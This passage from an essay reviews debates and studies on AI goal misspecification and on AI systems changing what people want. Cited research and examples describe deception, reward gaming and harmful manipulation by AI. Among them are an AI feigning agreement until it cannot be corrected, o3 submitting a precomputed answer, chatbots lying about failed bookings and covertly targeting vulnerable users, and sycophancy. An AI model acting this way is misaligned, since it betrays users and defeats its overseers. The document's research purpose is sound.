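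Danaher is unsure what to make of Bostrom's possibilities. They sound outlandish, but it is hard to judge plausibility for an agent unlike any that exists. The sequence shows that a carelessly worded goal usually has some perverse solution. Whether an AI would adopt that solution depends on how its goals work, which is what critics have focused on.

### Hibbard's objection

In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a proposal to reward an AI for smiling faces. The proposal also included voices and body language. Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces once it was powerful enough.

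Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the question contradictory because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He wrote that even the neural networks of 2006 could learn the difference, and he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that training examples never settle what a category means. He told a story, which he admitted might not be true, about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on the Army's. The researchers had photographed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

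Yudkowsky also argues mathematically that labelled photographs alone cannot settle which category an AI learns. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible images. Each possible category either includes or excludes each image, so the number of categories is 2 to the power of *that* number. A set of labelled photographs rules out some of these categories, but a vast number still fit. If the photographs show smiles, frowns, cats and boats, they are equally consistent with a category of smiles that includes molecular smiley faces and one that does not. The choice between them depends on how the AI generalises. Yudkowsky says the right answer seems obvious to Hibbard because Hibbard knows what he wants the AI to do.

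Hibbard's proposal would fail even if the AI's idea of a smile matched his in every case. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so the proposal would appear to work until the AI was strong enough to wire their faces into permanent smiles. Yudkowsky had already made a similar point in a mailing-list message, which *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes and answers. Yudkowsky said that an imaginary drug, "euphoride", would satisfy Hibbard's definition of happiness, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins.

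Hibbard's objection makes a galaxy of smiley faces seem less likely, but it does little against the bliss case. An AI that mistakes a mannequin for a person has made a classification error that better recognition could correct. But an AI that drugs a woman until she smiles at everyone has correctly classified her as a human being showing every sign of happiness.

In 2004 Hibbard amended the proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would help define happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes.

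### Loosemore and the infallible machine

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) turned Hibbard's complaint into a general argument. The title refers to a remark by the psychologist Gary Marcus that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. Judging by the evidence on wanting and liking, dopamine would be the wrong chemical, but the dispute doesn't depend on which chemical is used.

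Richard Loosemore argues that scenarios like the jars make two incompatible assumptions about the AI. It is so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it believes that benevolence could mean forcing people into something they violently oppose. If a person proposed bottling everyone to make them happy, we would question that person's sanity, and Loosemore sees no reason to call the same proposal superintelligent when a machine makes it. To defeat humanity, the AI would have to understand many things at least as subtle as happiness, including what people will do to protect themselves. He thinks anyone who expects it to fail completely at understanding happiness but succeed brilliantly at understanding the rest should explain why.

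Loosemore traces the problem to the kind of machine writers had in mind, which he calls a Canonical Logical AI. It stores its knowledge as explicit statements, combines them by rules of logic, and has written goals and a formula that scores possible states of the world. This design isn't absurd in itself, but Loosemore thinks the frightening scenarios also rely on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", according to which the AI acts on its conclusions without ever considering that its reasoning may have produced a foolish one.

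A superintelligence would have many reasons to doubt itself. It would know that abstract terms are vague, that new information can overturn old beliefs and that its probability estimates contain errors. It would also know that it has to cut its searches short, and that its conclusions can depend on where it stops. Its programmers could also tell it that the dopamine drip is the opposite of what they intended, and that its reasoning is prone to this kind of error. According to Loosemore, the scenario only works if the AI then replies that it doesn't care. He thinks an AI that knew it was fallible but was built to treat its conclusions as infallible would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

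Loosemore predicts that the result would be a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence". Such a system spreads its knowledge and motives across many small elements instead of keeping a master list of goals. Each element adjusts itself to satisfy weak constraints that link it to others, and the whole system settles into a state that satisfies most of them fairly well. Putting everyone on a drip might satisfy a constraint about pleasure, but it would clash with thousands of others, about consent, what people say when asked, and what a happy life usually contains. No single badly written goal could override all the rest. Loosemore points out that nobody had ever built a generally intelligent machine of the logical kind, whereas the roughly seven billion people alive were already swarm relaxation systems.

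People are not an entirely reassuring example, because the surgeons who performed lobotomies had all the usual human constraints and many believed they were helping. But Loosemore's guess about design has held up well. Today's language models are neural networks that store what they have learned across billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes out their goals in logic.

### Knowing what people meant

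Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger reply that an AI could know what people meant without wanting it. Bostrom makes the same point in a passage that Danaher quotes for the IEET. The AI may well understand that nobody meant electrodes, but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind, so it cares about their intentions only as a means to that goal. For instance, it might find out what they meant so that it could pretend to agree until they could no longer change it.

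This reply exposes a gap in Loosemore's argument. An AI can doubt all its beliefs, including its belief about which plan would produce the most pleasure, and still have no reason to stop pursuing pleasure. When the programmers protest, the AI learns that its plan isn't what they intended, but that is evidence of an error only if the AI was trying to do what they intended.

In Bensinger's 2013 version, developers have to give an AI its first goals while it is still weak, when neither they nor it understands human values very well. By the time it understands human values better than anyone, it will use that understanding to pursue the goals it already has. The developers could tell it to adopt better values once it is wise enough to recognise them, but they would have to specify what "better" means, which is the problem they started with. Barnett (2023) points out in *Evaluating the historical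 value misspecification argument* that Bensinger's genie obeys the goal it received all too exactly and is indifferent only to the intention behind it.

Barnett also quotes a comparison from MIRI's research agenda. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but knowing this has not made them abhor contraceptives.

One possible remedy is a separate part of the program that checks the AI's plans against what the programmers say they meant. Yudkowsky thinks such checks are a good idea, but that the AI could still change people instead of serving them. If its goal is for the programmers to be satisfied with its code, rewiring their brains might satisfy them more than any change to the code. Loosemore asks why an AI instructed to consult the programmers before acting would rewire them first.

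Whether changing people is easier than serving them depends on the AI's goal. If it wants the programmers to end up approving, rewiring them achieves that. If it must get the approval of the programmers as they are now, before it alters anyone, rewiring them first would break the rule. The AI's goals would then forbid altering people, and the argument that this is the easier way to satisfy them would fail. But developers would still have to get the AI to adopt the rule and keep it after becoming powerful.

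### After language models

For many years nobody could test any of this, because no machine understood ordinary language well enough. Barnett argued in 2023 that MIRI should regard alignment as easier than it had thought because of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He distinguishes between an AI that understands human values, an AI that gives people a usable way of rating outcomes, and an AI that cares about those ratings. MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But Barnett claims that MIRI also expected a usable way of rating outcomes to be very hard to obtain, and that GPT-4 came close to providing one. When asked whether an outcome is good or bad, it generally gives sensible answers in plain words that people can check.

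Barnett's evidence includes a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*. In the film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett does not expect near-future AIs to fail so dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron, though he is not claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values. Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected superintelligences to have trouble modelling reality.

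Barnett's argument weakens the premise that an AI's goal will concern some crude feature of people, such as their smiles. Developers no longer need a stand-in they can write in code, because one model can judge another's behaviour. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, published in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, and the developers then train it on the results. A language model asked whether humanity should spend eternity lying contentedly on the ground will answer no, and it doesn't need a complete theory of the human good to do so.

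A model that rates outcomes about as well as an average person may still be unreliable when a much cleverer AI has selected the outcomes for their high ratings. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better than human-level moral judgement. That seems right for everyday use, but less so if a superintelligence is searching for the model's mistakes.

Evidence also suggests that a present-day model can understand an intention and act against it. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated on programming tasks. In one case, o3 found the scoring system's precalculated answer and submitted it. METR later asked it ten times whether it had done what the user intended, and it answered no each time. Cheating on a test is very different from altering people, and it may be a habit left over from training rather than a lasting goal.

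*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published by Yudkowsky and Soares in September 2025, describes a risk that does not depend on an AI taking instructions literally. As Carlsmith summarises it in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, training rewards an AI for its behaviour and may leave it with strange drives that happen to produce that behaviour. The same drives could lead to catastrophe once the AI is more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. So an AI might come to care, in some distorted way, about the condition people are in, even though nobody told it to make them happy.

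Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, shares some of this concern but is less pessimistic. He accepts that an AI can know what a concept means without being motivated by it. But he thinks an AI that learns human concepts early in training is more likely to end up with motives based on them. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about "inclusive genetic fitness", because nobody had that concept until recently. A language model, by contrast, learns what helpfulness and honesty mean from human writing before developers start to shape its behaviour. If Carlsmith is right, MIRI's comparison with contraceptives is misleading.

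He also thinks that people who worry about alignment treat strange behaviour in new situations as a sign that alignment is hard, but do not treat good behaviour in new situations as a sign that it is easy.

Carlsmith's main argument is that developers should try to build an AI that follows instructions safely and rejects opportunities to go rogue, even if its other motives are odd, rather than one whose long-term aims they would trust it to pursue without limit. Its refusals would not have to match human morality in every detail. Many image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes that no human would.

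An AI with a crude theory of welfare could still leave people's brains alone if it refused to alter anyone without their consent. Some developers already have related rules. For example, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them not to influence people in ways that bypass their rational agency.

Carlsmith concedes that if an AI pursued slightly wrong long-term aims as hard as it could, the resulting world would be roughly valueless by human standards. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange, smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power over people. He also acknowledges that an AI with long-term aims may look for the "nearest unblocked strategy", meaning the most effective plan that its refusals still allow. Bostrom gives a similar example in which programmers tell an AI to make people smile without directly interfering with their facial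 muscles, and it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles instead.

An AI that refused to operate on anyone's brain could still shape what people want by choosing which embryos to implant or by influencing how children are raised. If developers forbade all influence on what children come to want, they would also forbid ordinary teaching and childcare. The AI would have to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence, and people often disagree about which is which.

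## Systems that gain by changing what their users want

Recommender systems, such as the one that chooses videos on YouTube, are scored on what users click. Some tastes are easier to serve, because more content suits them or because the people who have them click more predictably. A system that plans ahead can therefore raise its score by moving users towards those tastes. The same reasoning applies to an AI that rewires people to enjoy lying on the ground, but recommender systems already exist and change people much less.

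Researchers have worked out mathematically when a system has an incentive to change what its users want, and have reproduced this incentive in simulations. Others have studied how chatbots affect their users.

### Scoring an AI when the scorer can change

In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an AI that acts over time, the AI takes a series of actions and a fixed formula gives it a reward after each one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the formula change along with the person doing the judging. Their model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process or DR-MDP, has five parts:

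- S is the set of states the world can be in. A single state is s.
- Θ (capital theta) is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A single cognitive state, θ, covers everything that affects how the person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI. A single action is a.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, if they start in s and θ and the AI takes action a.
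- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward, meaning the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to the AI for taking action a in state s and ending up in s′.

The AI follows a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, over a horizon of H steps. The symbol ξ (xi) stands for everything that happens during those steps, and U(ξ) is the total score the AI tries to maximize.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, U is usually the sum of the rewards. In a DR-MDP, the same action can please a person in one cognitive state and appal them in another, so someone also has to decide which state's rewards go into the sum.

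An influence incentive exists when every best policy makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would if the AI did nothing. The change counts even if it is a side effect that the AI does not aim at.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he goes back to his usual self. The usual Bob gives the AI −100 for showing him the theories and 10 for doing nothing. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives it 100 for showing them and −100 for doing nothing.

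Suppose the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, he gives a score of −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100 × (H − 2) over H steps. Doing nothing totals 10 × H. Over two steps, the totals are 0 for influence and 20 for doing nothing, so the AI should leave him alone. Over three steps they are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. With any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects when it starts. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they count each click when the user makes it.

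The result depends on how much Bob values his ordinary life. If he gave the AI a reward of 60 for doing nothing, the AI would gain from influencing him only over more than five steps. If he gave it 100 or more, it would never gain from influencing him.

Someone who thinks that only a person's happiness at each moment matters could accept the result, since Bob does end up more satisfied. Carroll and colleagues reply that the sum treats the scores of two very different Bobs as if they were on one scale. If the usual Bob objected more strongly and gave −10,000 to make sure the AI never changed him, the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores for the same reason, and the two could keep doing this without end.

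Theorem 1 in the same paper generalizes the calculation about Bob to a person with two possible cognitive states, in a finite world where each action has a predictable result. The AI can move the person from the original state to the other one, but never back. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than under any policy that leaves the person unchanged, then over a long enough horizon, every best policy for real-time reward will change the person.

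This is because the AI loses points only once, when it makes the change, and gains points at every step afterwards. If an operation lost it a million points and then gained it one point per step, it would break even after a million steps. Bob does not strictly fit the theorem, since he recovers when the AI stops, but his case works in the same way. The theorem does not establish how far ahead real systems plan. But if an AI planned over centuries, even a person's desperate resistance to surgery would subtract little from its total.

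Shortening the planning horizon solves the problem in Bob's case, but it fails with clickbait. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves users disillusioned, so they give lower scores later. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will serve it. Looking further ahead prevents this, which is partly why YouTube tried longer horizons. But a system that plans further ahead can also find strategies that take longer to work, such as getting users addicted.

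### Eight ways to count a person's preferences

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose scores should count. The table applies them to a woman in Bob's position, with the same scores as his. She objects to being altered, but if the AI altered her, she would be content and want to stay that way.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What an AI with this objective does to her |
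|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Alters her if the horizon is longer than two steps |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to everything that came before | Alters her, even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Leaves her alone, but keeps her altered if she starts out altered |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the AI | Leaves her alone |
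| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the AI may not change how they would have developed | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Leaves her alone, but keeps her altered if she is already altered |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Leaves her alone or alters her, depending on which set they chose |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Leaves her alone, because her present self objects |

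Final reward gives the AI the most freedom to change what people want, because it doesn't count the objections they had before they were changed. It also resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people compare a model's answers after reading them. An answer can therefore flatter or mislead raters before they score it.

The researchers propose a rule called ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. The AI's policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI picks one that no other improves on for every state. The rule would protect the woman in the table, but it would also forbid much ordinary help.

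In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her on the couch. She does not want to be nudged when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The numbers are the same as Bob's, so a rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike, and ParetoUD leaves Diana on the couch. Anyone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone is relying on something outside the formula, such as a judgement about which of a person's preferences have moral authority.

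### Serving the original preferences

A natural response to Bob's case is to have the AI serve the preferences he started with. Under initial reward, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 at every step, however much he comes to enjoy them, while doing nothing earns 10. No later gain makes up for the first loss, so the AI leaves him alone whatever the horizon.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the same rule harms him, because the AI now gets a reward of 100 a step for showing him more conspiracy content. If he somehow recovered his usual views and asked the AI to stop, it would ignore him and convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Periodically relearning his preferences might not help, because a locked-in Bob would ask to stay as he is. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants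 while he still endorses some unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would then keep encouraging habits that he might have come to question without it.

Initial reward does not guarantee that the AI will leave a person's preferences as they were. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each further step at −10. The AI carries on because the original Derek would have approved. Natural shifts reward has the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had done nothing.

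The rule would do most to protect people who are alive and unaltered when the AI takes control. It would do much less for descendants the AI has altered. A child engineered to be content has no earlier preferences, so an AI that served the child's first preferences would be preserving the ones it had designed.

### Experiments with simulated users

Earlier work by some of the same researchers shows this incentive in a simulation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues represented each simulated user's taste as an angle, initially near 130 degrees. Users mostly chose items close to their taste, and their taste shifted towards whatever they expected the system to offer. The researchers made users more predictable near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could earn more from users with those tastes.

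They then compared a recommender that maximised engagement one step ahead with one trained to maximise it over the whole interaction. Across 1,000 simulated interactions, the far-sighted recommender scored 7.49 for engagement and the short-sighted one 5.71. But when the researchers scored the same choices by users' initial preferences, the far-sighted recommender got −0.08, close to zero, and the short-sighted one 1.99. The far-sighted recommender had moved users toward similar tastes and then recommended what suited those tastes.

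The researchers also tried a remedy that rewarded the recommender for engagement, for suiting users' initial preferences and for suiting the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations. This raised its score by the initial preferences to 6.21 but lowered engagement to 5.28, about 30% below what the unrestricted far-sighted system achieved. The researchers describe the loss as slight, but it might matter to a company that depends on clicks.

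Carroll and colleagues designed this simulation so that a far-sighted system would act on its incentive, and they say not every real setting will be like that. At the time, nobody had measured how much recommenders change people's preferences in practice.

Two years later, Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran a similar test with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. In another, users asked a chatbot for a booking it couldn't make. Within a few rounds of training, the first chatbot was encouraging users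 to do harmful things, and the second was falsely telling them that their bookings had gone through.

Not every therapy user would realistically reward such behaviour, so the researchers repeated that experiment in a setting in which only 2% of users would. The model learned to recognise them from details of their background. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

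Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying about its failures but began to talk customers out of travelling.

When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the model almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answers, so this does not prove that the model believed it was helping. But such reasoning could reassure developers about a model that was manipulating people.

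In much of this, the model games approval without changing what anyone wants, since the therapy users wanted the drugs before they asked. In a third setting, closer to Bob's case, users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead. All the users were simulated, and these models were trained over only one or two steps of conversation. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the models did not become much more harmful, so it remains unclear whether a longer horizon makes influence more attractive, as Theorem 1 predicts.

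### What chatbots do to the people who use them

Some controlled experiments with real people concern sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common it was in 11 leading models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

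The researchers then tested how flattery affects people in two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel and an AI's answer, and imagined being the person who had asked. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a flattering AI or one that did not automatically take the user's side. On a seven-point scale, people with the flattering AI rated themselves more in the right, by 2.04 points in the imagined quarrels and 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. They rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

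The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total and finds that the 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did.

In these experiments, the flattering AI changed people's judgement, and people rewarded it for doing so. A developer who trained a model on their ratings would make it more flattering without deciding to. However, the effects in real conflicts were modest, and participants reported only their intentions, so we don't know how many eventually apologised.

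Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for similar effects in ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations that people held with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were looking for conversations that might weaken a person's control over their own life by distorting their picture of reality, taking over their judgements about values, or taking over decisions that ought to express those values. Severe risk of distorted reality was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

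It was harder to establish whether such a risk had turned into harm. The researchers found signs that users had taken on a distorted picture of reality in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users, for example, sent romantic messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and said "it wasn't me". The study detected no users who had ended up with value judgements that were not their own, the kind of change closest to the changed-values case. But people whose values had shifted might not notice, and would have little reason to come back and complain. The researchers think their figures are probably too low.

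About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Their share of the rated set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. The classifier agreed with human judges more than 95% of the time, but ratings one level apart on the four-level scale, such as "moderate" and "severe", counted as agreement.

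Companion chatbots give the clearest evidence of people coming to want something they did not want before, in this case the chatbot itself. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. People became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions, and most attached to the moderate ones. Over a month, their distress at the thought of losing the AI grew by an average of 1.92 percentage points a week. It grew faster with relationship-seeking versions, but also rose among people whose AI avoided closeness, as it did in every group. The quality of the relationship declined over the same period. This resembles the split between wanting and liking that Robinson and Berridge found in addiction, though the study did not measure users' brain activity.

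People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their AI companions often claimed to have needs of their own, which left users feeling responsible for them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it that she loved it. When one man complained that he was tired of studying, the conversation turned to his companion's needs. Interviews can't establish how common such experiences are, but these show how a companion can keep users by relying more on their sense of duty than on their pleasure.

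A chatbot can also change people's minds for the better. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average. The effect lasted at least two months. This is the opposite of Bob's case, and few people would want developers to prevent it.

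### Persuasion through a screen is not surgery

The people in these studies only read text, and they could close the window, ask a friend or change their minds the next day. A person whose values an AI had rewritten directly would have no such chance, because whatever they used to reconsider would have changed too. A one-point shift in how right someone feels about a quarrel is also a much smaller change than a doctor losing interest in curing disease.

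Training has also strengthened the habit of flattery, which a chatbot can have without any lasting goal about the condition people are in. The scenario of altered survivors requires an AI that has such a goal and keeps pursuing it once it is powerful enough to do as it likes. We can't tell from the ratings of 2025's chatbots whether a superintelligence would have that kind of goal or keep anyone alive. A low rate of harm isn't reassuring either, because a system that can only send messages couldn't have performed surgery on anyone.

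The evidence does support the narrower claim that ordinary training can produce a system that changes people without anyone intending it. This can happen when the system's score depends on people's approval and changing them is an easy way to get it. The developers in these cases wanted a helpful product, and in the experiments of Williams and colleagues the model had started out safe.

### Proposals to limit the influence

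Several proposals from 2026 hold that an AI cannot avoid influencing what people want, so developers should control that influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that preferences have layers, from momentary urges to lasting values, that they change over time, and that people form them partly through interaction with tools and with one another. In their view, an AI should therefore satisfy people's existing preferences and also keep the way those preferences develop within certain limits. For example, people should be able to endorse the changes on reflection, and the AI's influence, measured against what would have happened under a baseline policy, should stay within a bound.

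If developers could build this, it would rule out the bliss case and probably all four cases. But it is only a framework, and most of its requirements are as hard to measure as the preferences themselves. Reflective endorsement is especially difficult because an AI that can change what people want might also change what they endorse.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, are more worried about lock-in. In their mathematical model, each person has a personal assistant with a picture of that person's values. The assistant updates this picture towards the person's real values at a rate λ, and pulls the person back towards the picture with a strength α. Experience pulls the person towards the values that best fit their circumstances, with a strength w. If those circumstances change at a steady speed v, and everyone's values move together, the model's equations imply that people's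 values lag behind the best-fitting ones by v × (1 + α/λ) / w. Without the assistant's influence, the lag would be v / w, so the assistant doubles it when α equals λ.

An assistant can hold people back just by faithfully serving them with slightly outdated information. People in the model use an assistant more when it matches their values, so they can keep trusting one while both fall behind changes in the world. Tomašev and colleagues recommend assistants that adapt as people and circumstances change.

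That would help Charlie, whose therapy chatbot is stuck with his old habits of thought, but it might not help Bob, since an assistant that readily adapts to his new values will also adapt to values it has given him. The model can't be used to test this, because its assistants only pull people towards their past values, never towards new ones that would make them easier to satisfy. The model also assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values, which many people would dispute.

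Personalisation makes the choice more urgent. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training a model on everyone's averaged preferences serves nobody well, and that models should learn what each user wants. She accepts that this could lead to lock-in and psychological manipulation, and proposes "bounded personalization", in which some safety rules stay the same for everyone. The experiment with 2% of users shows why these fixed rules would matter, because that model caused harm by learning whom it was talking to.

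Limits on an AI's influence usually need a baseline, an account of what a person would have wanted if the AI had left them alone. For a recommender system, Carroll and colleagues could use random recommendations as a rough stand-in. It is much less clear what to use for people living under an AI that runs the world. Descendants whom the AI has engineered may have no baseline at all, because without the AI they would never have existed.

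## How an AI that almost cares about people could end up altering them

A recommender system can change its users' tastes while optimizing only for clicks. A more advanced AI might have preferences about people that resemble concern for them but differ in some important way. Such an AI could keep people alive because it values something about them, but alter them because it values something else more than their wishes.

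In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against placing AIs on a single scale from hostile to kind. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% kind, and wouldn't necessarily leave humanity a respectable share of the future. An AI might give all human values a small weight alongside its other goals, and spend a little of its wealth on a future people would like. Or it might hold only some human values and devote all its resources to them. They argue that people who hope for a small share of a good future tend to confuse these two cases.

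### A missing value

The best-known incomplete set of values lacks only a preference for novelty, so the AI repeats the same "best" day for ever. The idea goes back to *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009), which names boredom as one of the three most important human qualities, along with sympathy and consciousness. Yudkowsky thought that losing any one of them would remove most of the expected value of the future, and that we might want to befriend aliens who had evolved all three.

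An AI that never got bored would still have some reason to try new things, but only while they might turn out better than what it already knew. Mathematicians call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Someone who moves to a new city should try many restaurants at first, because they can return to a good one for years. Once no untried restaurant is likely to beat the favourite, the trade-off favours eating at the favourite every night. People don't do this, because they get tired of the food. An AI without boredom would use some resources to find the best possible moment and then, Yudkowsky suggests, fill whole civilisations with minds living through it again and again.

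Most living people in such a world would be sick of repeating the best day within a week. The AI could wipe their memories every night, or it could remove their capacity for boredom. An AI that lacks a value can therefore end up removing it from people, because by its own standard it would be curing them of something that spoiled their enjoyment.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a thought experiment. They say developers could in principle aim an AI at whatever people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser and knew more, without having to list every human desire and give it a weight. But they call it a "pipe dream" to do this with AIs that companies grow by present methods and do not understand.

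Carlsmith shares the worry about slightly wrong long-term aims, but he makes an exception for an AI that also gives some non-trivial weight to an aim that is exactly right. Much of the disagreement about altered survivors is about how likely such an AI is.

### Preferences that interfere with one another

An AI could also have a real preference for keeping humans but want them changed. Human conservationists would edit parasites out of nature if they could, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect any preference an AI had about humans to be similarly affected by its other preferences. They imagine an AI with one drive a bit like curiosity and another a bit like conservationism. Observers might take both as signs of a humane character. After becoming superintelligent, the AI might satisfy its curiosity in some way that involves no consciousness, and preserve a version of humanity it had edited to suit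 its tastes.

An AI that likes having humans around but dislikes waste would prefer humans who eat and own less than we do. If it also dislikes unpredictability, it would prefer humans with settled habits. Each further preference whose satisfaction depends on human behaviour gives the AI another reason to alter people, and present-day humans are very unlikely to be the ones who best satisfy all its preferences together.

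People alter many of the things they love. In a later online discussion of the same question, one writer imagined someone who loves their country's culture and gains the power to rewrite every detail of it. That person would probably change so much that compatriots who loved the culture just as much would find the result abhorrent. Breeders have made dogs prettier and more obedient because they like dogs.

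Most of us, however, would not take our friends apart and rebuild them. The same writer attributed this to thousands of years in which people complained about clumsy care and often had enough power to make the carers listen. A medieval king with godlike powers might have made his loved ones miserable while meaning well. Developers do correct chatbots that treat users badly, but the writer doubted that any known training method would supply as much correction as people have given one another. An AI's care for us might therefore resemble our care for animals or cultures more than our care for friends.

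### Many ways to give people what they want

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it. That generous-sounding phrase has many readings. The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might fulfil people's spiteful and vengeful desires as well as their loving ones, even though they might have outgrown the spite given time. Or it might decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.

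Even one person's wants are ambiguous. A man on a diet who is looking at a cake has an urge to eat it, but if asked, he would say he wanted to lose weight. After an hour's thought and a talk with his friends, he might say he wanted to stop worrying about his weight. After years of reflection, he might want something else. Yudkowsky calls roughly the last of these "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were more the people they wished to be. An AI could serve any of the others and truthfully report that it was giving the man what he wanted.

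Soares asks whether an AI with this preference would let a baby grow up. A baby wants milk, warmth and company, and has no wish to become an adult with different wants. An AI that served only the baby's current preferences might keep it a baby, which would alter the person by preventing them from growing up.

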